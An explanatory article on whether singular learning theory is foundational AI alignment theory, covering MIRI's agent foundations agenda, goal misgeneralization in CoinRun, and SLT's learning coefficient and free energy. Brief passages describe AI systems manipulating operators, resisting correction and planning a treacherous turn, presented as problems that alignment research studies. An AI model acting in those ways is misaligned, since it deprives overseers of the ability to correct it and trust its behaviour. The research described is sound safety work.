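# Whether singular learning theory counts as foundational alignment theory

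## What the dispute is about

Singular learning theory (SLT) is the statistician Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of how models learn when many parameter settings give the same predictions, as in neural networks. It relates what such a model learns to the geometry of the set of parameter settings that fit the data about equally well.

The dispute is over whether singular learning theory (SLT) is a foundation of AI alignment theory. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems, especially very capable ones, reliably pursue goals that are good for people. Researchers at Timaeus, a small nonprofit, and since June 2026 at the larger organisation Resolution, hold that alignment needs a science of how training shapes AI systems and that SLT can be the basis for that science. Critics reply that even an accurate theory of learning is the wrong kind of theory for alignment, because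 alignment is a problem about the goals of agents and SLT has no definition of an agent or a goal. Others accept SLT as one foundation among several.

The answer matters because the label "alignment theory" affects where people and money go. Resolution, founded by researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team, aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and raise an initial $100–150 million. Its launch announcement lists five research areas. It puts SLT under "learning theory" and agent foundations, the older attempt to say precisely what agents, goals and sound reasoning are, under "game theory". The list is provisional because the final portfolio will depend on which research directors join. Each director will have substantial autonomy over direction and hiring, so their opinion about what alignment theory is will fairly directly affect which jobs are created.

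The dispute also affects teaching. In the dialogue *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott (2023) asked what they would do to strengthen the field with two capable full-time people and $500,000. One idea was a course that would show academics that conceptual work on alignment has intellectual substance. Anyone who designs such a course has to decide whether to teach SLT in the first week or in an optional week at the end. Another idea was to send junior alignment researchers to work beside senior scientists in other fields, so that they could look for a connection together. MacDermott tentatively named Daniel Murfet as an academic who was easy to reach. Murfet, a mathematician, later gave up a tenured post to apply SLT to alignment.

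### Two goals that fit the same training data

Much of the older theoretical work takes its definition of alignment from *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which defines an aligned smarter-than-human system as one that reliably pursues beneficial goals. Under this definition, someone has to specify the goals, and the system has to pursue them even in situations its programmers never imagined. The system also has to cooperate while people change it, since early versions will contain mistakes.

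In machine learning, developers choose a training objective that scores a neural network's outputs, and an automatic process adjusts the network's parameters until those outputs score well on the training data. Developers control the training objective directly but not the objective the model ends up with, because training selects a model only by its outputs on that data. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making the model pursue the goal it was trained for rather than another goal that fits the same data. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which deals with the case where a trained model is itself an optimiser, a system that searches for ways to achieve some objective. *Outer alignment* is the separate problem of choosing a training objective that captures what the developers intended.

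In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For the experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end are different goals, but on those levels they require the same behaviour and earn the same reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The researchers separately counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck as failures of capability, so the result concerns an agent that still plays skilfully but heads for the wrong place.

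*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication and a simple fix for this agent. Training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to make the agent pursue coins anywhere. But the fix worked because the researchers already knew which two goals they had to tell apart. Nobody has a list of the goals to tell apart for a general-purpose system trained on vast and varied data.

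CoinRun is a small example and doesn't show how often large models go wrong in this way. Its agent also may not have a goal. It may have learned a set of reflexes that together move it right, without representing the end of the level as something to reach. Determining which description is correct requires an account of what a goal is and a way to look inside the network, and the two sides of the dispute disagree about which of these needs is more basic.

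### What agent foundations first meant

The critics' idea of a foundation goes back to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000 that turned to the alignment problem around 2003. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (December 2014) presented Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, then titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. The words "agent foundations" were added to the title later.

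Soares and Fallenstein start from the limits of testing. They describe a search algorithm meant to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found that solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. A much more intelligent system would find stranger solutions, so it is not enough to rely on good behaviour in tests and a gut feeling that it will continue. They ask for a formal understanding of exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and exactly why this practical system should be expected to solve it. The "why" had to wait until practical smarter-than-human systems existed, but researchers could begin at once on the "what", which was a theoretical question.

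The largest part of the agenda is the design of highly reliable agents, and its questions are quite abstract. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff gave a precise account of an ideal learner, which considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and is scored on how well it predicts the next observation. His learner is outside the environment it studies. A real machine is part of the world and runs on its physics, and Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equally precise statement of the learning problem for such a machine. They also wanted to know how to define a goal in terms of a model of the world. Suppose someone asks an agent to make as much diamond as possible and defines diamond by the arrangement of its atoms. If the agent models the world with quantum physics, or with some program in which nothing corresponds neatly to an atom, it is unclear what in that model counts as diamond.

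The rest of the block covers decision theory (what an ideal procedure for choosing would look like), logical uncertainty (how to reason well with limited powers of deduction, for instance about the output of a program that would take too long to run), and reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself. Another part of the agenda covers tolerance of human error. According to the agenda, a smarter-than-human system would by default have reasons to manipulate its operators and to resist changes to itself. Researchers would like such a system to be *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down.

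Soares and Fallenstein wanted problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would face, whether it came in ten years or in a hundred, and hardly any of the problems they chose depend on how the agent is built. They also limited themselves to tools for designing aligned systems in particular, rather than intelligent systems in general. A general theory of how neural networks learn is an odd candidate by that standard, since it applies equally to networks with good goals and terrible goals.

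From 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both then at MIRI, restated the programme in *Embedded Agency*, which derives its problems from the fact that an agent is part of the world it acts in. They added the problem of subsystem alignment, which is how to keep the parts of an agent from working against the whole. This problem includes the case of a trained model that pursues its own objective inside a larger process, so inner alignment became part of the programme. Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, counts the 2019 work on learned optimisation as part of the same tradition.

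One of the people who introduced the name "agent foundations" has since defined it as either work oriented toward the original agenda, which focused on reliable agent design and approached corrigibility and value learning from there, or work on the confusions set out in *Embedded Agency*, which are mostly the same questions plus subsystem alignment. The same person thought "agency foundations" might have been a better name, because the aim was to understand the components of agency, such as good reasoning, planning and self-modelling, and nobody should want the first general-purpose AI to be an agent in every sense of the word.

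SLT does not count as agent foundations under this definition. It comes closest on subsystem alignment, because that problem includes what develops inside a system during training.

LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, gives a looser definition on its *Agent Foundations* page, which collects posts on the subject. The page refers to "fundamental confusions about intelligent agents", where agents are minds that try to bring about what they want, and notes that people disagree on whether alignment requires resolving them. Its sample questions still come mostly from *Embedded Agency*, but the posts filed under it range much more widely. They include lectures on statistical learning theory and a post titled "Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?". Forum users apply these labels, so the list is weak evidence of what specialists would accept, but it does show that the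 forum's readers draw no firm line between theories of agents and theories of learning.

### How the name came loose

MIRI moved away from agent foundations in stages. According to its January 2024 strategy update, it concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy work in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the newer work had "largely failed". MIRI continued some smaller-scale support for agent foundations in 2021 and 2022, then turned to policy and public communication in 2023. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says the organisation had become more pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development.

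In June 2024 MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered redirecting the team or keeping it as a separately funded group, but decided against both. At the end of the year MIRI (2024) judged that alignment research in general had also gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". The team's researchers had to find their own support. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) reported that he had been without a job for more than a month and asked readers to support his work directly.

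MIRI's stated reason for the withdrawal is lack of time. None of these statements retracts the questions or suggests that a better theory had replaced them. In the January update, MIRI complains that most of the alignment field works on topics that miss the core difficulties, or assumes those difficulties away. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that MIRI thought agent foundations had asked the wrong questions and should be succeeded by a theory of learning. It is equally poor evidence against SLT, which the statements do not discuss.

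The withdrawal further weakened the link between the name "agent foundations" and its original meaning. In November 2023, Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott were already deliberately using the term for something broader than MIRI's version, and wondering whether the broader thing needed a new name. Once the team had gone, MIRI, whose agenda had fixed the narrow meaning, was no longer paying anyone to work on it under that name. In one forum exchange about MIRI's pessimism, a defender of agent foundations, who plainly counted SLT as part of the field, objected that the pessimism did not apply to all of it and gave SLT as one of the lines of work that still looked promising.

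Work on foundational theory in the narrow sense now continues at Resolution, which set up an agent foundations team in 2026 with Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Kaarel Hänni and Jeremy Gillen, to carry on in the spirit of the MIRI team. Gillen adds that by joining they are not endorsing all the other work done there. Resolution now employs both SLT and agent foundations researchers, presumably on a partly shared budget, which makes it harder to put off deciding what each field is for.

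### Three senses of "foundational"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "foundation", which can mean at least three things.

Plate tectonics is the foundation of much of geology in an *explanatory* sense. It explains mountain ranges, ocean trenches and earthquake belts, which geologists had mapped separately, as results of the slow movement of large plates of the earth's outer shell. It does not define what makes a building safe or predict whether a particular house near a fault will stand. An explanatory foundation for alignment would play roughly the same role for trained networks, explaining why training on certain data produces one internal structure and not another.

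Computer chess has a foundation in a *conceptual* sense, and Soares and Fallenstein take it as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, don't follow necessarily from one another. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution in terms of a tree of moves and replies and a procedure for searching back through it. The full tree is far too large to build, but his description made it possible to say what a practical program approximates, and therefore why a given shortcut ought to work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do the same for general intelligence. In alignment, a conceptual foundation would explain what agents and goals are, and what it takes for an agent to be aligned.

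Structural engineering has an *assuring* foundation. Its theory of forces and materials lets an engineer work out before construction whether a bridge will carry a given load. Gillen argues that engineers in most fields can reason precisely about situations they have not seen and base their designs on that reasoning, but that AI developers cannot. For alignment, an assuring foundation would give developers grounds to trust a system before using it in conditions that no test can reproduce.

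The CoinRun agent raises a different question under each sense. An explanatory theory would have to explain why training produced an agent that heads for the wall, when pursuing the coin would have earned just as much reward. A conceptual theory would have to establish whether "it wants to reach the wall" is a true description of the agent, and what would make it true. The developers would want an assuring theory to give them a warning before they moved the coin, or at least a way to work out which changes to the game were safe.

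A theory can be foundational in one of these senses and not in another, and the parties to the dispute often have different senses in mind. When supporters of SLT call it foundational, they are mostly making an explanatory claim, and they hope that explanation will lead to assurance. The aims that Resolution announced at its launch fit this pattern. It wants principled reasons to be confident that good behaviour in controlled settings will carry over to settings that nobody can control. These reasons range from a better scientific understanding of deep learning to asymptotic guarantees. An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a training method lowers the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level once quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Resolution aims to prove this under assumptions about the training process, and does not expect to prove it for neural networks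 themselves. The critics' objection is mostly conceptual, and someone could accept everything that SLT's supporters say about how networks learn and still object.

Agent foundations does not automatically qualify as foundational alignment theory either. At least one person in that field describes its connection with alignment as historical and motivational but not technical. On this view, alignment researchers started the field and hope it will help, but its proper task is to understand agents for their own sake. That would make it a conceptual foundation for the study of agency, and leave open how much assurance it could provide about any actual AI system.

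The 2014 agenda suggests how the three senses might fit together. Soares and Fallenstein wanted confidence, which is the assurance sense, and they thought it required a formal understanding whose two parts are close to the other two senses. Stating exactly what problem a system should solve is conceptual work. Showing why a particular practical system will solve it is largely explanatory work, and for a neural network the explanation would have to include how training shaped it. SLT could then contribute to the part of the agenda that had to wait for real systems. A critic can accept this and still object to the order of work, because explaining why a system solves its problem requires a statement of the problem, and there is not yet a generally accepted one for alignment. Supporters can answer that geologists mapped and explained a great deal before they had settled definitions, and that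 developers have already built powerful AI systems and will not wait for definitions either.

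## What singular learning theory says

SLT began as a correction to ordinary statistics. Statisticians commonly measure a model's complexity by counting its parameters, and several standard formulas depend on that count. These formulas fail for neural networks and many older models. Watanabe replaced the count with a measure based on the volume of parameter settings that fit the data almost as well as the best one.

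### Parameters, loss and the posterior

A statistical model has adjustable numbers called parameters, and each setting of them assigns a probability to every possible observation. In a neural network, the parameters are the weights, and there may be billions of them. Here $w$ denotes one complete setting and $d$ the number of parameters, so the possible settings form a $d$-dimensional space.

The loss of a setting measures how badly it predicts. In SLT it is minus the logarithm of the probability the setting gave to what happened, averaged over examples. (All logarithms here are natural unless marked otherwise.) A setting that always gave probability 0.9 to the right answer has a loss of about 0.11, and one that always gave 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, note that common training objectives such as mean squared error fit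 this definition. The training loss $L_n(w)$ is the average over the $n$ training examples, and the population loss $L(w)$ is the average over everything the data source could produce. The shape of the population loss is what matters in the theory, although nobody can compute that loss for real data.

A Bayesian learner does not pick a single setting. It starts with a prior $\varphi(w)$, which spreads probability over the settings before any data arrive. It then multiplies the prior at each setting by the probability that the setting gave to the data. Since the loss is an average of logarithms, that probability is $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, and the result is the posterior:

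$$p(w \mid \text{data}) = \frac{\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}}{Z_n}$$

Here $Z_n$ is the total of the numerator over the whole parameter space, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. A region's posterior weight is its share of that total.

A region can get a large share of the posterior probability because its settings have low loss or because it contains a lot of settings. With 1,000 examples, a setting whose loss is lower by 0.01 has a posterior density about 22,000 times higher, given the same prior. A region with slightly worse loss can still get the larger share if it is big enough. Most of SLT is an exact account of this tradeoff between fit and volume.

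### When many settings give the same predictions

Classical statistics assumes that different parameter settings give different predictions, and that every small change to a setting changes the predictions by a detectable amount. The second condition means that the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to a small change in each direction, is positive definite everywhere. A model that meets both conditions is *regular*, and any other model is *singular*.

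Two small models show the difference. The first predicts a number from two inputs as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The second has one input and predicts $w_1w_2x$, so it is a two-layer linear neural network with one unit per layer. Both have two parameters, but in the second, the settings (1, 6), (2, 3) and (3, 2) all predict $6x$, so the model is singular.

Suppose the number to be predicted has nothing to do with the inputs, so the best prediction is always zero. The first model always predicts zero only when both weights are zero. The second does so when either weight is zero, so its best settings form two lines that cross at the origin. If the first model's inputs are uncorrelated and equally spread, its loss above the minimum is proportional to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, while the second model's is proportional to $w_1^2w_2^2$.

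Large networks have many such redundancies. For example, some networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged. Doubling the weights into one of these units and halving the weights out of it does not change the network's behaviour. In *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Murfet calls this kind of redundancy boring because it is present everywhere. He finds SLT interesting because regions of parameter space can differ in the kind and amount of redundancy, or *degeneracy*, they have, depending on how the model solves its problem there.

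Nearly every model that extracts hidden structure is singular, according to Watanabe's *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022), which lists mixture models, hidden Markov models, matrix factorisations and Boltzmann machines alongside neural networks. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, two standard tools for choosing between models, penalise each model for its number of parameters. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) points out that both criteria assume regular models and are not valid for singular ones.

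### The learning coefficient

For a small tolerance $\epsilon$, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the share of parameter space, measured by the prior, where the loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. This share shrinks as $\epsilon$ does, and the *learning coefficient* $\lambda$ describes how fast.

For the two small models, let the weights have a uniform prior on the unit square. In the first model, the settings with $w_1^2 + w_2^2 < \epsilon$ form a quarter disc of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The quarter disc has area $\pi\epsilon/4$, which is about 0.00008 at $\epsilon = 0.0001$. This area is proportional to $\epsilon$ to the power 1, so $\lambda = 1$.

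In the second model the condition is $w_1w_2 < s$, where $s = \sqrt{\epsilon}$. If $w_1$ is below $s$, every value of $w_2$ qualifies, which gives a strip of area $s$. If $w_1$ is above $s$, then $w_2$ must be below $s/w_1$, and integrating from $s$ to 1 gives a further $s\log(1/s)$. The total is

$$V(\epsilon) = \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\bigl(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1/\epsilon)\bigr)$$

At $\epsilon = 0.0001$ this share is about 0.056, roughly 700 times the share in the first model. Its main factor is $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. It also has a logarithmic factor because the two lines of best settings cross.

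Lau and colleagues illustrate with another loss, $w_1^2w_2^4$, for which $\lambda = 1/4$. The table gives the share of the unit square that is near-optimal for all three losses.

| Tolerance $\epsilon$ | $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ ($\lambda = 1$) | $w_1^2w_2^2$ ($\lambda = 1/2$) | $w_1^2w_2^4$ ($\lambda = 1/4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0079 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 | 0.056 | 0.19 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000008 | 0.0079 | 0.062 |

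Watanabe's general result is that, for small $\epsilon$,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\bigl(\log(1/\epsilon)\bigr)^{m-1}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$, the *multiplicity*, is a whole number. The multiplicity is 1 for the first and third losses, so they have no logarithmic factor, and 2 for the second.

In a regular model the loss near its minimum looks like a bowl. The near-optimal settings form an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ in each of the $d$ directions, so its volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$ and $\lambda = d/2$. Degeneracy lowers $\lambda$. In Murfet's example, a model has ten parameters but the loss near the minimum is a sum of only eight squares, so two parameters can move freely and $\lambda$ is 4 instead of 5. In this sense $\lambda$ is an effective half-dimension, as *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear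 Models under Confounding* (2026) puts it. Counting free directions is not enough in general. The loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ has $\lambda = 1/4$, which no sum of squares can give because each square contributes 1/2.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) interpret the learning coefficient in terms of information. Halving the permitted error leaves a smaller set of settings, and $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits needed to pick out that set. The first small model needs one extra bit per halving, and the second, in the limit, needs half a bit.

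Finding $\lambda$ is hard when the loss has a complicated shape. Watanabe's method uses a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, which guarantees that some change of coordinates turns the loss into a product of powers. Suppose that in the new coordinates the loss is $u_1^{2k_1}u_2^{2k_2}\cdots$ and the change of coordinates stretches volume by a factor proportional to $u_1^{h_1}u_2^{h_2}\cdots$. Then $\lambda$ is the smallest of the values $(h_j + 1)/2k_j$, and $m$ is the number of coordinates that give this smallest value.

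The loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ already has this form, with no stretching, so both coordinates give 1/2 and the multiplicity is 2. For $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, on the half of the square where $w_2$ is no larger than $w_1$, substituting $w_1 = u_1$ and $w_2 = u_1u_2$ turns the loss into $u_1^2(1 + u_2^2)$. The factor in brackets stays between 1 and 2, so it doesn't affect the exponent. The stretching factor is $u_1$, so $\lambda = (1 + 1)/2 = 1$, and the other half of the square gives the same answer by symmetry. The calculation is much harder for realistic models. Murfet recalls when working out $\lambda$ for one model took a PhD student and serious algebraic geometry.

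A lower learning coefficient $\lambda$ means a simpler solution in SLT's sense, but this simplicity is relative to the model. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter $w$ between 0 and 1 that mixes two functions, $w^8f_1(x) + (1 - w^8)f_2(x)$. Suppose $f_1$ returns its input unchanged and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. If the data come from $f_1$, the best setting is $w = 1$, and $\lambda = 1/2$. If they come from $f_2$, the best setting is $w = 0$, where the loss is extremely flat, and $\lambda = 1/16$. The lookup table is therefore the simpler solution for this model, even though $f_1$ has a much shorter description. Lau and colleagues think the example is contrived and that the parameters of real networks act more like source code than like tuning knobs. Whether that makes a lower learning coefficient correspond to a shorter description is an open question.

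### The free energy formula

The volume law leads to a formula for the posterior. The *free energy* is $F_n = -\log Z_n$, minus the logarithm of the total that appeared under the fraction in Bayes' rule. A low free energy means that the model as a whole, averaged over its prior, gave the data a high probability. Watanabe proves that for large $n$

$$F_n \approx nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n$$

where $w_0$ is a setting with the lowest population loss. There is also a smaller term, $-(m-1)\log\log n$, and a remainder that does not grow with $n$.

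A rough argument shows where the logarithm comes from. The posterior multiplies the weight of a setting by $e^{-n}$ for each unit of excess loss, so after $n$ examples the settings that keep substantial weight have an excess loss of about $1/n$ or less. These settings occupy a share of about $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$ of the parameter space, by the volume law. The negative logarithm of that share is $\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$.

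The classical Bayesian information criterion is the same formula with $\lambda$ fixed at $d/2$, which gives $nL_n(\hat{w}) + \frac{d}{2}\log n$, where $\hat{w}$ is the setting that fits the training data best. Watanabe's earlier paper, *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), introduced a quantity that agrees with the free energy to leading order in singular models and reduces to the classical criterion in regular ones.

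The first term penalizes poor fit and grows in proportion to the amount of data. The second penalizes complexity and grows much more slowly. With 10,000 examples, the classical complexity penalty is 9.2 for both small models, since each has two parameters. The SLT penalty is also 9.2 for the first model, but only about 2.4 for the second (4.6 minus about 2.2 for the logarithmic factor).

The same formula applies to regions inside one model, and this is the form that matters most for deep learning. Take two regions A and B, each around its own minimum of the loss. Up to smaller terms, the logarithm of the posterior odds for A over B is

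$$n\,(L_B - L_A) + (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n$$

If two regions have equal loss, the one with the lower learning coefficient gets more posterior weight, and its advantage grows with the amount of data. Watanabe calls this internal model selection.

If the losses differ, the result depends on how much data there is. Suppose A's loss is higher by 0.01 but its learning coefficient is lower by 2. After 100 examples, the fit term favors B by 1 and the complexity term favors A by 9.2, so A is several thousand times more probable. The terms cancel at a little under 1,500 examples, and by 10,000 B is overwhelmingly more probable. The posterior has moved fairly abruptly from a simple, less accurate solution to a complex, more accurate one. SLT researchers call this a *phase transition*, by analogy with water freezing. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies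 the same comparison to a simple misaligned solution and a complex aligned one.

Free energy also determines how well a Bayesian learner predicts. The expected loss on the next example is the expected increase in free energy from $n$ examples to $n + 1$. Since $\lambda\log(n+1) - \lambda\log n$ is close to $\lambda/n$, the expected loss on new data is about $L(w_0) + \lambda/n$. For a regular model, the second term is $d/2n$, so a singular model with a small $\lambda$ can need far less data than its parameter count suggests. This result assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data, so it does not cover changes such as moving the coin in CoinRun.

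### Measuring complexity around one trained network

The learning coefficient defined so far is determined by the best settings in the whole parameter space. A trained network is at one setting $w^*$, which may not be among the best. Lau and colleagues therefore define a *local learning coefficient* (LLC). They draw a small ball around $w^*$ in which no setting has a lower population loss than $w^*$, apply the volume law only inside the ball, and take the exponent. The idea was implicit in Watanabe's work. The global learning coefficient is the smallest of the LLCs at the settings with the lowest loss.

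Researchers had previously tried to measure complexity by the flatness of a minimum, usually through the curvature of the loss. But rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit changes the curvature even though the network still computes the same function. The usual formula also takes the logarithm of a product of curvatures, which is undefined in a singular model because some of them are zero. The LLC avoids both problems. A smooth, reversible change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by a bounded factor, which leaves the exponent unchanged.

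Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. They perturb the trained network at random, in a controlled way, and see how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat{\lambda}(w^*) = n\beta\,\Bigl(\text{average of } L_n(w) \text{ over the samples} - L_n(w^*)\Bigr), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}$$

The samples come from a modified posterior. The factor $\beta$ reduces the weight of the data, so the samples spread out more than they would under the true posterior. A penalty proportional to the squared distance from $w^*$ keeps them nearby.

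School calculus is enough to see why this gives $\lambda$, at least roughly. Near $w^*$ the amount of parameter space with excess loss close to $t$ is proportional to $t^{\lambda-1}$, the derivative of $t^\lambda$. The sampler weights it by $e^{-n\beta t}$. The average excess loss is then

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty t^{\lambda}e^{-n\beta t}\,dt}{\int_0^\infty t^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta t}\,dt} = \frac{\lambda}{n\beta}$$

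by integration by parts, and multiplying by $n\beta$ leaves $\lambda$. For example, with a million training examples $n\beta$ is about 72,400. If the trained network has a loss of 2.000 and the samples average 2.001, the estimated LLC is about 72.

Lau and colleagues draw the samples using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at $w^*$. Each step moves the weights slightly downhill on the loss of a small random batch of data, pulls them back towards $w^*$, and adds random noise. A step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. The samples do not represent the modified posterior until the loss stops rising, so Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of steps in their experiments.

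The method needs careful tuning. If the steps are too small, the sampler does not spread out far enough before the run ends, and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, numerical errors make the estimate too high or cause the calculation to break down. If the pull towards $w^*$ is too strong, it hides the effect of the loss's shape. The estimate can be negative when the sampler finds settings with a lower loss than the starting point. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a related measure that estimates the local volume itself, partly because it needs only a few samples, whereas SGLD needs many passes through the data.

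The estimates can be checked against exact values in only a few models. The most realistic are deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinearity, so the whole network amounts to one matrix multiplication. Miki Aoyagi has derived their exact learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks with about a thousand to 100 million parameters, and their estimates came close to the known values. The estimates remained accurate when the starting point was a setting reached by training instead of the true one. However, Aoyagi's result is for the global learning coefficient, while the experiments estimated the local one at a randomly chosen best setting. Lau and colleagues expect the two to differ little in these networks but have not shown it.

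For other networks there is no known value to compare the estimates with. Murfet says in the AXRP interview that researchers have "basically no idea" whether the estimates are accurate for language models, and that the absolute values are probably wrong. He has more confidence in how the estimates change during training. Lau and colleagues also only conjecture that the LLC stays the same when a distance penalty replaces the ball, and they have not worked out what conditions the penalty's strength must meet for this to hold.

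### What the theory assumes

The theorems on free energy and generalisation are about Bayesian learning, in which the learner predicts by averaging over every parameter setting, each weighted by its posterior probability. Nobody can do this exactly for a large network. Developers instead use stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly makes a small change to a single setting to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples, and they deploy the final setting.

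Gradient descent does not necessarily find the settings with the highest posterior probability, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge. Applying the free energy formula to ordinary training therefore requires the hypothesis that gradient descent tends to end up where the posterior is concentrated. Wang and Murfet cite some theoretical and experimental support for this hypothesis but say that it is not a theorem. In the theory, phase transitions happen as $n$, the number of examples the learner has seen, grows. Researchers who look for phase transitions during training therefore also assume that later training steps correspond in some way to larger values of $n$.

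The formulas also become exact only as the number of examples, $n$, goes to infinity, and $\lambda$ describes the volume of near-optimal settings as the tolerance goes to zero. With finite data, the smaller terms can matter. In the second small model, at 10,000 examples, the $\log\log n$ term cancels nearly half of the complexity penalty.

The remaining conditions are more technical. The examples must be independent draws from a fixed source. The parameter space must be bounded, and the prior must not be zero at the best settings. (Jeffreys' prior, a well-known choice, is zero at singularities, and with it $\lambda$ is at least $d/2$.) The loss must be an analytic function of the parameters, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. ReLU networks do not in general satisfy this, because each unit's output has a corner at zero.

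Watanabe's main results also require *relatively finite variance*. This means that all the best settings give the same predictions on data from the source, and that the random variation in a setting's measured loss shrinks in step with its excess loss. The condition holds if the model is regular, or if some setting reproduces the source exactly. If it fails, the free energy can follow a different formula. Lau and colleagues consider it unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data.

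The LLC also requires the trained setting $w^*$ to be a local minimum of the population loss and at least as degenerate as any equally good setting nearby. In practice, researchers use whatever setting they reach by training on a finite set of examples.

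## The case that alignment needs this theory

SLT was about twenty years old when alignment researchers took an interest in it. Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators, mostly in Japan, had done nearly all the work. Murfet, an algebraic geometer, took it up because he wanted to understand deep learning. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel asked him what SLT could contribute to alignment, and Murfet recalls in the AXRP interview that he replied that he didn't think it was useful. The alignment research he could follow as a mathematician, by people such as Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, seemed to him far from statistical learning theory.

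He changed his mind as he read more about alignment and came to expect that simple scaling would keep making AI systems more capable. He thought the phase transitions of Bayesian learning might serve the same purpose as stages of growth in the study of embryos, letting researchers follow how structure forms inside a network.

### Developmental interpretability and Timaeus

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, July 2023) turned this idea into a research agenda. Interpretability researchers usually start from a finished network when they try to work out how it computes its outputs. Developmental interpretability starts from the changes during training that produced the network, because a network with billions of parameters may go through far fewer important changes. The working hypothesis was that enough structure forms in phase transitions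 for researchers to usefully divide the problem up by transition.

The hope was that researchers who could detect a transition would know when and where to look inside the model. In the best case, they could intervene before a dangerous capability or a misaligned value formed, or stop the training run. One commenter on the agenda thought this understated the value of detecting transitions. The commenter's reasoning was that a model changes gradually between transitions, so people watching it can extrapolate, but extrapolation fails at the transitions themselves.

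Hoogland, Murfet and others founded Timaeus in October 2023, with $142,000 in initial grants, to pursue this agenda and bring mathematicians and scientists into alignment research. They said the strongest criticism of their plan was that nobody knew how common phase transitions were in real networks, or whether they made a good target for alignment.

The programme soon expanded beyond studying development. In *38.2*, a short episode of AXRP (Filan 2024), Hoogland said that researchers can also take one snapshot of a model and study how the geometry around it changes with the data. A change in geometry might show that the model handles the new data by a different method. By then Murfet and his students were doing most of the theory, and Timaeus was trying to scale the tools up to the largest models. Hoogland hoped the tools would eventually help developers judge when a test result predicts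 behaviour in actual use, and detect a model planning a *treacherous turn*, in which it behaves well until it is in a position to stop.

### From training data to behaviour

The fullest statement of the case is the position paper *You Are What You Eat*. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue, in outline:

1. Developers align today's models mainly by shaping the data they train them on.
2. Training data shapes the internal structure of a model, meaning the algorithms and representations it learns.
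3. Internal structure decides how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data.
4. Two models can score equally well and have different internal structure.
5. Developers therefore cannot infer from good scores how a model will behave in conditions that the tests left out.
6. To be confident about those conditions, they need a theory of the whole chain from data, through structure, to behaviour.

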